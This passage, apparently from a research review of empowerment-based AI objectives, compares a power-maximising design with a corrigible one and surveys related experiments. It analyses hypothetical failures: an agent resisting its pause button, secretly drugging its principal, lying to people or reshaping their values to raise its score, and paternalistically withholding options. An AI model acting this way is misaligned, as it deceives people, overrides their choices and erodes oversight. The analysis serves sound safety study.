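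The difference is clearest when the principal orders a shutdown. In one of the paper's examples, a corrigible system realises that it will be unable to help while it is off, but it shuts down without protest because obeying such orders quickly is part of its purpose. If it is halfway through painting a car, it may ask whether to put the paint away first. Heitzig and Potham's robot would instead weigh the loss of its help against the value of the pause button.

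Potham and Harms also address the agent's own power. Their system should acquire resources only as the principal directs. If told to make a video game, for example, it should not seek more computing power. In another example, the principal often gets drunk, and the system could secretly drug them to stop them wanting alcohol. This would make the principal more capable, but the system holds back, partly because drugging them might shift power from the principal to itself. Heitzig and Potham's formula does not include this consideration.

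Even here, the agent still has an instrumental reason to gather power. Potham and Harms describe with approval a system that spends its free time on research and design to make its principal rich, so that the principal will have more time to correct it. The principal then has to tell it to stick to theory on certain subjects. Potham and Harms call the system's work low-impact, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule about resources.

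The larger problem is what the principal might order. In one example, the principal tells the system to kill a burglar. The system warns that this can't be undone and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but obeys when the principal insists. Heitzig and Potham's agent would have a strong reason to refuse, since the burglar's power counts as much as anyone's and death would take nearly all of it away. The aversion to inequality in P would also count against helping a principal dominate other people, whereas a purely corrigible system would help. Potham and Harms want to deal with such orders through qualified principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits on certain actions, which leaves much of the system's safety to institutions that would have to be built around it.

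Neither approach has been shown to work in a powerful system. Potham and Harms present a research plan with no experimental results, and Heitzig and Potham's analysis of the buttons is purely theoretical. A corrigible system is dangerous if its principal is malicious or careless, while an agent that maximises L may resist correction if its measure or its world model is wrong.

It might be possible to combine the two. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes. At each step, the system predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent any change to its goals without giving up any reward, and it chooses an action by that prediction. The system makes these predictions as if no change will happen, so it gains nothing by actually preventing one. If this worked for L, the robot would have no reason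 to disable its pause button, however helpful it believed itself to be. Hudson's tests produced corrigible behaviour in small gridworlds and in language models that received the method as part of their instructions. The tests did not include an objective like L, which depends on how the agent will behave later.

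## When more power is not what the person needs

An agent could serve a person badly even if it never gathered power for itself and always let people switch it off. It works to keep the person's options open, but they may want to close some of them. It may also be able to raise its score by changing the person, and it may misjudge what they can do.

In his forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued that the conflict between power and what people want mostly disappears in the long run, because nearly any distant aim is easier to reach with health, knowledge, money and influence. The further ahead an agent plans, the more closely the best plan for a person's power should match the best plan for their real aims, so the agent would not need a detailed model of human values.

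Cannell meant channel-capacity empowerment. One reader pointed out that capacity would be very high if a machine encrypted everything a person did and used the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would determine everything, but the person couldn't use them to get anything they wanted. Individual power, I, doesn't have this problem, because C would be close to zero for every goal. But other replies to Cannell also apply to I.

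### Goals that use up options

Tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree both choose to have fewer options. Stephen Zhao uses these examples to argue that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even if they lose power by doing so.

Zhao also cited an experiment by Du and colleagues, in which a software copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. The copilot's objective included a term for the pilot's empowerment. When that term had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, since a craft that hasn't landed can still go in any direction.

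Cannell replied that the game is too short to be a fair test. In a longer game with limited fuel, hovering would end in a crash, while a pilot who landed safely would have years of options ahead. Cannell also saw the submarine tourists as exchanging money for knowledge and a story to share. These replies answer the two examples well, but Cannell conceded that an agent maximising only long-term power would never approve of an expensive meal eaten alone at home. Zhao added that it is hard to choose how far ahead the agent should look. The agent hovers if it doesn't look far enough ahead, but looking too far ahead leads it to never let anyone spend their money.

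Heitzig and Potham's measure has a similar problem. Suppose a hall has eight one-way doors, each leading to a different room. A visitor who can enter any room immediately has about 3 bits of power. Once inside the room they wanted, they have 0 bits, because they can reach nothing else. Their power drops when they get what they want, so the agent has a reason to delay them.

C limits the delay because it depends on what the agent will actually do. If the robot will never open the doors, the eight rooms don't count as available. But the robot can still make the visitor wait. With a discount factor of 0.99, a visitor who has to wait 100 steps for any of the eight rooms has 0.1 bits of power, which is still more than a visitor already in the room they wanted.

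Promises are easier to accommodate, because people usually give up one option to gain others. Suppose a visitor can do four things alone, and a companion will help with three more if the visitor promises to give up one of the four. The promise raises the visitor's power from 2 bits to 2.6, so the agent should favor it. Being able to take a lifelong vow of silence, by contrast, counts as one reachable goal among many, but after the person has taken the vow, the measure shows mainly a loss.

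### The coma pill

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham analysed an extreme case of giving up options. A robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma, and it can take the pill back if the person hasn't used it. While awake, the person can reach an effective number of x goals. Having the pill adds at most one more, the goal of being in a coma. In the coma, the person can reach only one goal, staying alive.

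Suppose x is 100, the parameters ξ and η are 1, and the agent's discount factor is 0.99. The agent tries to keep the discounted sum of the person's terms low, and each term is 1 divided by the effective number of goals. Without the pill, the term is 1/100. With an unused pill it is 1/101, which is better by about 0.0001 per step. In the coma the term is 1, which is worse by 0.99 per step, permanently. After discounting, the permanent loss counts for about 100 steps. The robot therefore provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. For large x, the general condition is approximately:

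p < ((1 − γ_r)/γ_r) × v/x²

Here p is the chance per step that the person takes the pill, and v, which is at most 1, is C^ζ for the goal of being in a coma.

The limit depends heavily on how much else the person can do. If v is 1, the agent gives the pill to someone with 1,000 reachable goals only if p is below about one in 99 million, but to someone with two reachable goals if p is below about one in 300. The agent would be most willing to supply the pill to people with the fewest options. Some of them may have thought hard about wanting it, but others may mainly need more options.

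Under the same calculation, the robot would tolerate more risk from dangerous things that are also useful. If a car raised the number of goals the person could reach from 100 to 200, the robot would accept a risk of permanent coma of up to about one in 20,000 per step.

### Protection or paternalism

Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will provide the pill only if the person is sufficiently rational and very unlikely to take it. This treats taking the pill as a mistake, but p, the probability of taking it, includes deliberate decisions too. The robot could guard against mistakes by requiring three requests in a row. If someone asks by mistake once in 1,000 steps, and the mistakes are independent, this cuts the risk to one in a billion. Someone with a settled wish for the pill would make all three requests, so they would still be likely to take it and the robot would still refuse.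 In protecting people from slips, the robot also overrules their considered decisions, which is paternalism.

Rationality doesn't help such a person. The 2025 agent's forecasts draw people's goals at random, so if even a perfectly rational person has 101 possible goals, one of which is to be in a coma, the agent predicts that they will take the pill about once in 101 steps. That rate is roughly 10,000 times the limit, so the agent would refuse the pill to everyone. Because it can also take the pill back, it would even confiscate one that the person already owned.

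A commenter on Cannell's essay, JenniferRM, raised the same issue with a less clinical example. After 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, someone decides to end their life with a ceremony and some art. Cannell accepted that an AI serving only that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, but suggested that by then the person might be powerful enough to ignore it. JenniferRM answered that if people had to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something they might validly want, the design would have failed. The AI would also object to any smaller loss of power.

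Cannell also suggested that an AI serving all of humanity might tolerate some suicides, since they would barely change the total. This reasoning doesn't apply to Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, which gives extra weight to the least powerful. With ξ at 1, if one person falls from 10 bits to 0, no gain to 1,000 other people with 10 bits each can offset the loss.

The best defence of the agent's caution is Cannell's example of Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure. This is a strong argument for protecting people whose wish to die comes from a treatable condition. But it doesn't cover the person who has already lived 500 years, and not everyone who uses the assisted dying laws in several countries. An agent that maximises long-term power can't tell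 these cases apart, because it ignores why a person wants something.

### Changing what the person wants

Steven Byrnes asked Cannell to compare two things an AI might do on a Monday. In one case, it gathers resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it brainwashes the person to want power more, so that from Tuesday onwards the person is better at gathering resources. Both raise the person's later power, but Byrnes considered only the first good and could not see how the formula would distinguish between them.

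Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. But an AI could do both, and persuasion may take little effort. In the essay, Cannell describes influencing people with clever words as "fairly low hanging fruit", and expects the AI to change some aspects of people's minds once those minds become the limit on their power.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, compared changing values to water running downhill, which keeps no trace of where it started if every river reaches the same ocean. Steiner argued that an AI whose only objective was to make people powerful would prefer them to want power for its own sake, whatever they had cared about before. Cannell answered that power serves any long-term aim, so the AI would have no reason to change people's aims, though it might try to make them more patient.

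Heitzig and Potham's measure handles part of this well. It doesn't depend on which goal a person actually has, so it stays the same if a robot makes a visitor want the library instead of the garden. The robot's forecasts of what the visitor will do don't change either, because the robot draws goals at random.

The robot can still gain by changing the visitor's habits. Suppose a visitor who saves money today will have 3 bits tomorrow, while one who spends it will have 2. If the visitor saves half the time, the robot values tomorrow at 2.4 bits. Making them always save would raise that to 3. The measure does fall when a habit gets in the way of a goal. If the visitor would otherwise manage to buy a meal 95 per cent of the time, but now saves out of habit 30 per cent of the time whatever they want, C for the meal drops to 0.67. The robot therefore has some reason to avoid creating compulsions,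 but it may still encourage the visitor to save more than they would choose to.

The agent can also raise its score by making people more careful. With 19 options on a menu, increasing the rationality parameter β_h from 3 to 7 raises the visitor's power from 2.4 bits to 4.2. The agent might therefore teach people or let them rest before a difficult choice. But it would earn the same score by giving the visitor a stimulant they hadn't agreed to take, if that had the same effect.

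### False beliefs that raise the score

Beliefs are another part of the person that the agent might change. Heitzig and Potham's dilemma, in which two people with one possible goal each can cooperate or defect, shows how much the agent could gain. The last column gives present aggregate power, P, with ζ at 2 and ξ at 1:

| What they do | Chance for the first person | Chance for the second person | P in bits |
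|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 | −1.83 |
| The first cooperates and the second defects | 1/3 | 1 | −3.32 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 | −6.17 |

Each person does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If both have correct beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other defects. The agent can't change the odds, but it can raise P by about 1.5 bits by convincing each person that the other will defect, which leads both to cooperate.

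Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better result might justify the manipulation. The average chance of success rises from 2/3 to 3/4, so two people who didn't know which of them would otherwise get the good outcome might agree to the deception. But it would be hard to keep up. After one round, each person would see that the other had cooperated. If both then expected cooperation next time, both would defect, and P would fall to −6.17 bits unless the agent deceived them again.

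A binding agreement to cooperate would achieve the same result without any false beliefs, but the example leaves this option out. Because the formula gives honesty no value of its own, an agent with both options would be indifferent between the agreement and the lie if both led to the same long-term power.

Heitzig and Potham therefore propose subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty would grow with the difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the agent predicts. They call this difference the Shannon divergence. If they mean the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, it can't exceed 1 bit per person. The total in the dilemma would then be 2 bits, because both people are certain of something false.

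With η at 1, the agent's reward is the negative of the sum used to compute P. The lie raises this reward from −10 to about −3.6, so the designer would have to multiply the penalty by more than 3.2 to outweigh the gain. When people have even less power, the gain from lying can be much larger, but the divergence has the same upper limit, so no fixed multiplier is enough for every case.

The penalty also leaves the agent other ways to manipulate people. It could tell both people that the first will defect. The second would then cooperate and the first would defect, making the prediction true and the penalty zero, even though the agent had decided who got the better outcome. The penalty does not cover false beliefs about the agent or the rest of the world either. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham added that the penalty would give the agent a reason to share its model of human behaviour with people.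 Sharing an accurate model would help, but the agent would also be rewarded for sharing a mistaken one.

### A flattering model of the person

A mistake about the person's abilities can make the agent harmful even if it never tries to change anyone. Suppose the robot believes a visitor's β_h is 7 when it is actually 3. It offers a menu of 1,100 options, expecting the visitor to get the one they want half the time, and calculates their power as 8.1 bits. The visitor actually succeeds less than 2 per cent of the time and has −1.5 bits of power. With the correct model, the robot would have offered 19 options and given them 2.4 bits.

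Heitzig and Potham worry about a systematic error they call "wishful thinking". If the process that trains the world model also benefits from high power scores, the model may come to overestimate what people can do, because assuming that the visitor can handle a long menu is much easier than teaching them to. They think the model of human behaviour is especially at risk, but they also mention the choice of possible goals and the level of detail in the world model.

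An obvious precaution is to train the model of the person separately and judge it only by how well it predicts behaviour. But the agent's actions can still affect the evidence. If a robot predicts that a visitor can't manage the stairs and always carries the visitor up, it will never observe them climbing and so won't correct its prediction. The visitor may also lose the ability through lack of practice. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some predictions influence what they predict, and suggest using the model to predict what would happen if nobody acted on its prediction. That might show that the visitor could learn to climb the stairs, but only if the model had learned about stair-climbing from other data.

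### Disempowerment in real conversations

Evidence from current assistants shows that some of these worries are practical. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used language models to screen the conversations and to rate them from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

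- **Distorted beliefs**, for example when the assistant confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against them.
- **Distorted value judgements**, for example when the user lets the assistant decide whether they are a good person.
- **Distorted actions**, for example when the user sends a partner messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

Severe risks were rare. The most common was distorted beliefs, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 per cent of those on software development. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent.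 These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

The ratings are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "mild" from one and a "moderate" from the other as agreement. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any risk or warning sign.

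In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues see this as a possible weakness of training assistants on short-term approval, but add that people may simply like to defer. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat a user's approval as proof that an assistant has left them better able to run their own life.

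Their notion of disempowerment is very different from a low I. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. They write that this concerns "outcomes, not capacities". A prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values is empowered in this sense, although the prisoner's I would be low. The two people in the dilemma are the reverse case, since the agent raises their power by giving them false beliefs.

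An agent that maximised I would have a reason to avoid some of the patterns in the study. Someone who believes their colleagues are spying on them will probably make worse choices, which lowers C for many goals. But a user who can get a polished message whenever they ask has gained an ability, even if they later feel the words weren't theirs. And I stays the same if an assistant gradually replaces a person's values with its own, as long as the person can still pursue every goal equally well.

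### Weighting goals by what the person seems to want

All three problems might be smaller if the agent knew something about the person's goals. Cannell proposed using learned human values for the near future and empowerment for the distant future. Zhao considered an agent that empowers a person until it detects that they have made up their mind, then switches to assisting them, but expected this to bring back many of the usual difficulties of working out what people want.

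Heitzig and Potham suggest a weighted version of I that allows a more gradual mixture, in which the agent starts with equal weights and updates them as it watches the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the original formula already fits this pattern. If C^ζ is the probability of success when the person has a given goal, then I is the logarithm of the number of goals plus the logarithm of the chance of success for a goal drawn at random, with every goal equally likely. As the agent learns about the person, it replaces these equal chances with better estimates.

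Suppose a robot gives the garden, the kitchen and the library equal weights of one third, and has time to unlock either the garden or both of the others. It chooses the kitchen and the library. Suppose the visitor then walks to the garden gate, which they would do 95 per cent of the time if they wanted the garden and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. The garden's weight rises to 0.90, and the robot unlocks the garden instead.

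Heitzig and Potham also propose that the agent gradually forget what it has learned, in case the person's goals change. If the weights move a tenth of the way back towards equality at each step and the robot sees nothing new, it will prefer the kitchen and the library again after 12 steps. The faster the agent forgets, the more it behaves like one that only empowers people and the less like an ordinary assistant.

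The weights could help someone who wants to give up options. Suppose the agent puts a weight of 0.9 on a person's wish for the coma pill and divides the rest among 100 other goals, all of which they can reach. With ζ at 2, the person's power is −3.3 bits without the pill and −0.15 bits in the coma, so the agent has a reason to provide it. But a person in a coma gives the agent no further evidence of what they want. If the agent forgets what it has learned about their goals, the weights become equal again and the person's power falls towards −6.7 bits. An agent that forgets in this way and looks far enough ahead would therefore still refuse to provide the pill.

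The mixture also gives up some of the protection that came from not guessing. Suppose the agent puts a weight of 0.01 on the library, and the visitor can reach each of the three rooms with probability 0.95. If blocking the library would raise the chance of reaching each of the other two rooms to 0.96, the agent will block it. With equal weights, the loss would far outweigh the gain, so the agent would leave the library open. A minimum weight of 0.1 for each room would also prevent the blocking, but with 1,000 possible goals the minimum would have to be below 0.001.

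A larger drawback is that the agent again has a reason to influence what people want. Suppose a visitor can reach the kitchen for certain but the garden only half the time, and the agent gives each a weight of one half. With ζ at 2, their power is −0.68 bits. If the agent persuades them to want only the kitchen, and then learns that they do, their power rises to 0 bits although they can't do anything new. The original formula doesn't reward this. A designer could weaken the incentive by making the agent learn more slowly, but the agent would then take longer to notice what the person really wanted.

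## Computing the measure, and what experiments have shown

The examples so far have been small enough to work out by hand. An agent that acts on long-term power, L, has to calculate it for every situation its actions could lead to, along with C for every person and goal. It can do this exactly in a small world without loops, but in a larger one it has to learn approximate values, which few experiments have tried.

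### Working backwards from the end

The exact method is *backward induction*, which calculates from the final states back to the present. Heitzig and Potham use it to avoid the circular dependence between C and the agent's policy. In the 2025 version, the agent also works out each person's assumed policy for every goal at each state before scoring its own actions. In the 2026 theory, the designer supplies these policies.

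Suppose a visitor stands in a hall and the world ends after two steps. In the first step, the robot unlocks either the garden and the kitchen or the library. In the second, the visitor enters the room they want with probability 0.9 if its door is open, and otherwise stays put. The possible goals are the three rooms and the hall. Both discount factors are 0.9, ζ is 2, β_r is 5 and the other parameters are 1. The agent fills in this table from the top:

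| State | Effective number of goals | I in bits | 2^(−L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any final state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Garden and kitchen unlocked | 2.31 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Library unlocked | 1.66 | 0.73 | 1.50 |
| Start | 1.51 | 0.60 | 1.92 |

The last row depends on the robot's policy at the start, so the robot has to compute that policy first. Lower values in the last column are better, so the odds in favour of unlocking the garden and the kitchen are (1.50/1.33)⁵, or about 1.8 to 1. The robot therefore unlocks them 65 per cent of the time, which makes C 0.47 for each of those rooms and 0.26 for the library. If it always took the better action, the visitor would start with 1.04 bits instead of 0.60, so soft maximisation loses the visitor 0.44 bits here.

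### Learning in two phases

When there are too many states to visit one by one, the agent can run its world model as a simulator and learn from samples. The 2025 method has two phases, which is possible because the assumed human policy does not depend on the agent's policy.

The agent first learns how people would act. For each person and goal, it simulates many runs in which the person mostly follows their current policy but also tries random actions, less often as learning continues. Other people behave as this person expects them to. The simulated robot increasingly takes the action that looks worst for the person's goal, because the 2025 model assumes that people expect the worst. After each step, the agent moves its score for the person's action a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

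The agent then freezes these human policies and learns C, power and its own policy together. It gives each simulated person a random goal to pursue and periodically draws new goals. After each step, it updates its estimates of C for the current goal, each person's effective number of goals, and the value of its own action.

The agent can estimate the effective number without adding up C^ζ over all goals. It can take one random goal, multiply its C^ζ by the number of goals, and average the results over many draws. For example, if C is 0.9 for two rooms and 0 for a third, and ζ is 2, a draw gives 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 two times in three and 0 otherwise. The draws average 1.62, the correct sum. The agent has to do this averaging before it calculates P, because P uses the reciprocal of the effective number, and a single draw of 0 would make the reciprocal infinite.

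### Where learning should settle down

Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably if the neural network is flexible enough, because the version that uses a table of scores is known to converge when scores change faster than policies. But in a world with loops, several policies may be consistent, as at the stiff lock, and an algorithm can settle on any stable one of them, so convergence alone doesn't show that the agent has the right model of the person.

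They are less sure about the second phase. Because the agent's policy and people's power depend on each other, an error in one can feed into the other and grow. Soft maximisation helps here. If two actions are tied, an error of 0.01 bits makes a strict maximiser switch completely from one to the other, which may make C jump. With β_r at 5, the same error raises one action's probability only from 50 to 51 per cent. Lowering β_r makes learning steadier but also makes the robot less competent.

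### Why large worlds are hard

The number of states grows very fast as people and objects are added. On a map with 25 open squares, a robot and one person can be arranged in 600 ways. Adding a key that can be on the floor, in the robot's hand or already used gives 1,800 states. A second person raises this to 41,400, and ten on-off switches raise it to 42 million. With ten people who each have five possible moves, there are nearly 10 million combined actions in every state.

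Sampling avoids listing all of these, and a single network can cover many people and goals if its input describes the person and the goal. But small errors in the network's estimates then add up over goals. Suppose a person can reach one goal for certain and none of 1,000 others, and the estimates of C for those 1,000 are typically off by 0.05. With ζ at 2, each error adds about 0.0025 to the sum, or 2.5 in total. The agent then estimates the person's power at 1.8 bits when it is actually 0. Lengthening the list of goals to be fair to everyone would make this error larger.

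The agent also rarely sees the whole state. Heitzig and Potham give a version of their equations in which everyone acts on their memory of past observations. If each step brings one of four observations, there are about a trillion possible memories after 20 steps.

Another shortcut is to ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps, H. The 2025 supplement gives a bound on the resulting error that is proportional to γ_r^H. However, the bound leaves out the discount factor for people's goals, even though C also depends on what people can reach in later steps. Suppose a visitor can reach any of 100 rooms, each 200 steps away, and the visitor's discount factor is 0.99. The rooms add 1.8 to the visitor's current effective number of goals, but an agent that looks 150 steps ahead counts none of them. Lowering γ_r would shrink the bound, but the agent would still miss the rooms.

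Heitzig and Potham also suggest splitting the work between robots that serve separate groups of people. Each robot would use its own world model most of the time, and the robots would combine their estimates only when their actions affected both groups. In the 2025 formulas, combining estimates this way is exact when η is 1, because L is then built from a plain sum over people. For larger η, Heitzig and Potham expect the error to grow at worst roughly in proportion to k^(η−1) for k robots. With η at 1.1, k^(η−1) about doubles when going from one robot to 1,000.

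No one has seriously tested any of these shortcuts. The August 2026 paper by Heitzig and Potham leaves scalable estimation and validation to a companion paper.

### The key and the door

The 2025 paper tests the two-phase method on one small map. A simulated person wants to reach a green square, but a locked door blocks the way and only the robot can use the key. The robot isn't told that the green square is the goal. Its list of the person's possible goals contains every open square, and its only objective is the person's long-term power.

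Heitzig and Potham used tables of scores instead of neural networks, with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Reliability exponent ζ | 2 |
| Inequality aversion ξ | 1 |
| Aversion to uneven power over time η | 1.1 |
| Both discount factors | 0.99 |
| Robot's β_r at the end of training | 5 |
| Random actions by the person at the end of training | 10 per cent |
| Chance that the person's goal changes, per step | 1 per cent |
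| Learning rate | 0.1 |

The simulated person received extra reward for getting closer to the goal, which was meant to speed up the first phase. A step that cuts the distance from five squares to four earns 5 − 0.99 × 4 = 1.04, while a step back to six squares earns −0.94. This kind of bonus doesn't change which policy is best. The robot and the person also received large exploration bonuses that faded during training.

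Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points. In all five runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so the person could pass. Its only reward for these steps came through their effect on the person's power. Moving aside is the most interesting step, because a robot that valued only an open door could have stayed in the doorway.

The result shows that the equations can produce sensible help in at least one case, but it is weak evidence for much more. A method that fails three times in ten would still succeed in all five runs about one time in six. The paper reports no comparison with other objectives, and a robot that maximised channel capacity would also have had a reason to open the door and clear the way. With only one person, the aversion to inequality had no effect. The robot also had no harmful shortcut and no way to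 make a commitment.

Suppose that unlocking the door takes ten steps and raises the person's effective number of goals from 5 to 15, and that a step in the wrong direction delays the unlocking by two steps. Under the published formula, with β_r at the test's setting of 5, the odds in favour of the right step are only about 1.2 to 1, so the robot should wander. Instead, it carried out the sequence cleanly, which suggests that it was taking its highest-scoring action each time, or that its learned scores exaggerated the differences between actions. In either case, the test provides little evidence about soft maximisation.

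The squares also fit the 2025 formula poorly, because it assumes a person can't reach the same goal twice, but someone can stay on a square or come back to it. Unless each run ends on arrival, the formula's "probability" counts repeat visits and can exceed 1. The 2026 definition of C avoids this by stopping as soon as the goal holds.

### Assistants trained on related measures

Other researchers have tested assistants on harder tasks and with real people, but with different objectives:

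| Work | What the assistant maximised | Whom it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Heitzig and Potham | Long-term power, built from C and I | One simulated person |
| Du and colleagues | Channel capacity, or the spread of reachable states | Simulated people and 20 real ones |
| Myers and colleagues | Effective empowerment | Simulated people |
| Ellis and colleagues | A rough stand-in for effective empowerment | Simulated programmers and 18 real ones |

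Only the key-and-door test used C or I as the objective. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated I in their 50,000 random situations, but no assistant acted on it. In their calculations, the best situation according to I was also the best according to channel capacity only about half the time, so an assistant's success with one measure is not evidence that it would have taken the same actions with the other.

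The outcomes of these experiments are closer to I than the assistants' objectives are. With ζ at 1, no discounting and equally likely goals, an assistant that doubles people's average success rate gives them one more bit of power, whatever its objective.

### Landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues compared an agent that ignored goals with one that inferred them from a poor list. When blocks surrounded the person, the two agents differed by about one bit on the scale just described. Goal inference was easier in a second layout, where two blocks trapped the person in a corner. There, the agent that inferred goals succeeded 90 per cent of the time even with every square on its list, compared with 100 per cent for the agent that ignored goals.

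For work with real people, Du and colleagues used a quicker substitute for channel capacity, the variance of final positions after random actions. In the corner layout, using this substitute raised the average number of steps from 5.2 to 8.8 and caused one failure in 100 trials. Variance measures distance more than choice. Two rooms 20 metres apart have a variance of 100, while ten rooms in a row, one metre apart, have a variance of about 8, so an agent using this measure would prefer to offer the two rooms.

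The main experiment used the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, in which a player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The copilot could override the player's commands. It received a reward for successful landings but couldn't see the flags, only the state of the craft and the player's last 20 commands. One version also received a small bonus for the variance of the positions the craft could reach. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding this bonus to a reward for landing, rather than a copilot rewarded only for empowering the player.

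The bonus usually helped simulated players. A player who gave wrong commands 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 12 per cent of games when playing alone, 9 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 31 per cent with the copilot that had the bonus. For a player who tended to repeat old commands, the two copilots did about equally well, at 38 and 37 per cent.

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the bonus copilot, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The bonus copilot slowed and steadied the craft. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier, scoring their agreement at 6.4 out of 7, against 5.6 for the ordinary copilot. They also tended to feel more in control with it, but that difference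 was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

This is good evidence that an assistant can help real people by making their situation more controllable. But it comes from one game, and the size of the bonus mattered a great deal, as the hovering copilot showed. The researchers chose it after trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players. Designers couldn't choose it this way for a task without a clear score.

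### Learning influence from experience

Random simulations work poorly when there are many possible futures. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the assistant instead learns from experience which later states tend to follow a person's actions. It trains networks to distinguish real pairs of situations and later states from mismatched pairs. One network takes the person's current action as input and another doesn't. The assistant's reward is the difference between their scores, which measures how much more likely the action made the later state.

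For example, suppose a visitor who hasn't moved yet is equally likely to end up in any of three places, one of which is a garden, and turning left raises the chance of the garden to 0.9. If the visitor turns left and then reaches the garden, the reward is log₂(0.9 ÷ 1/3), or 1.4 bits. The average of these rewards over what actually happens equals effective empowerment, up to a constant.

Myers and colleagues compared this method with the variance measure on grids with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, the methods ended up about equal, though the new one learned more slowly. With more blocks, the new method did clearly better, and the variance measure did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

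They also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The partner was a program trained to imitate recorded play. Average scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Variance measure | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

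The new method scored highest in every kitchen, beating the random assistant by between 21 and 40 per cent. The random assistant did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and far better in the third, so the other methods were weak baselines. In the cramped room, an assistant that maximised the variance measure did much worse than one with no objective, which shows that a crude approximation of a reasonable measure can fail badly.

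Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people. It learns by trial and error alongside its partner, so a person would have to put up with its early mistakes. The two-phase method could avoid this by making its mistakes inside the world model, if the model was good enough.

### Finishing only the obvious code

Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant without trial and error. They took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how likely the text after the cut was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. They reasoned that text a model can predict carries little information about where the program is going, so a person loses little influence by letting the assistant write it.

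The unpredictability of a person's next words is only an upper limit on how much those words can influence the future, so predictable text can't matter much. Unpredictable text may not matter either. For example, a programmer's choice between two names for the same variable may be hard to predict but make no difference to the result. An assistant trained to stop where the text becomes unpredictable will therefore sometimes stop where the programmer has nothing important to decide.

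The programs used for training came from another language model's attempts at 4,138 competition problems, so even the "human" text was artificial. In the first test, a language model took the programmer's place on 554 new problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens, or word fragments. The new training raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over ordinary training on the same programs. If all the problems start from the same empty file, each problem is one goal for a person in that state, and the improvement is about 1.5 bits of power when ζ = 1.

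Ellis and colleagues also devised a score very close to C, a chance of success discounted for effort instead of time. A correct program scores 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written) and a wrong one scores 0. If the programmer reads 1,000 tokens of suggestions and writes 200, a correct program scores 0.82. The new assistant had the best average score, so a method based on a quantity related to effective empowerment did well on a measure very similar to the average C.

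The study with 18 programmers gives less information about ability. Its results show that the new assistant got in the way less, but not that people solved more problems with it. Each participant worked on one problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. The comparison assistant was the same model without the special training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's. Because the new assistant made fewer suggestions, people accepted fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. They also deleted a quarter less of what they had accepted.

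The two tests also used very different thresholds. With the simulated programmer, the assistant learned from continuations to which the model gave a probability of at least 80 per cent. For the study with people, the researchers lowered this to about 6 per cent after a pilot. The lower threshold may suit people in a hurry, but it allows a continuation to count as obvious even when the model gives it a low probability.

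### Measuring power in systems people already use

A company could measure people's power without training an assistant to increase it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a calculation that uses two rates from a system's logs, how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and how often the same events would have satisfied a randomly chosen goal. The standard formula for the divergence between these rates gives a minimum for how much people's goals shape what happens. If people succeed 80 per cent of the time and a random goal would be satisfied 10 per cent of the time, the minimum is 2.0 bits. If people's success rate falls to 50 per cent, the minimum falls to 0.7 bits.

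The logs contain only the goals people actually pursue, whereas *I* covers everything they might want. People who learn that a system can't do something will probably stop asking for it, so their success rate may stay high, or even rise, as their options shrink.

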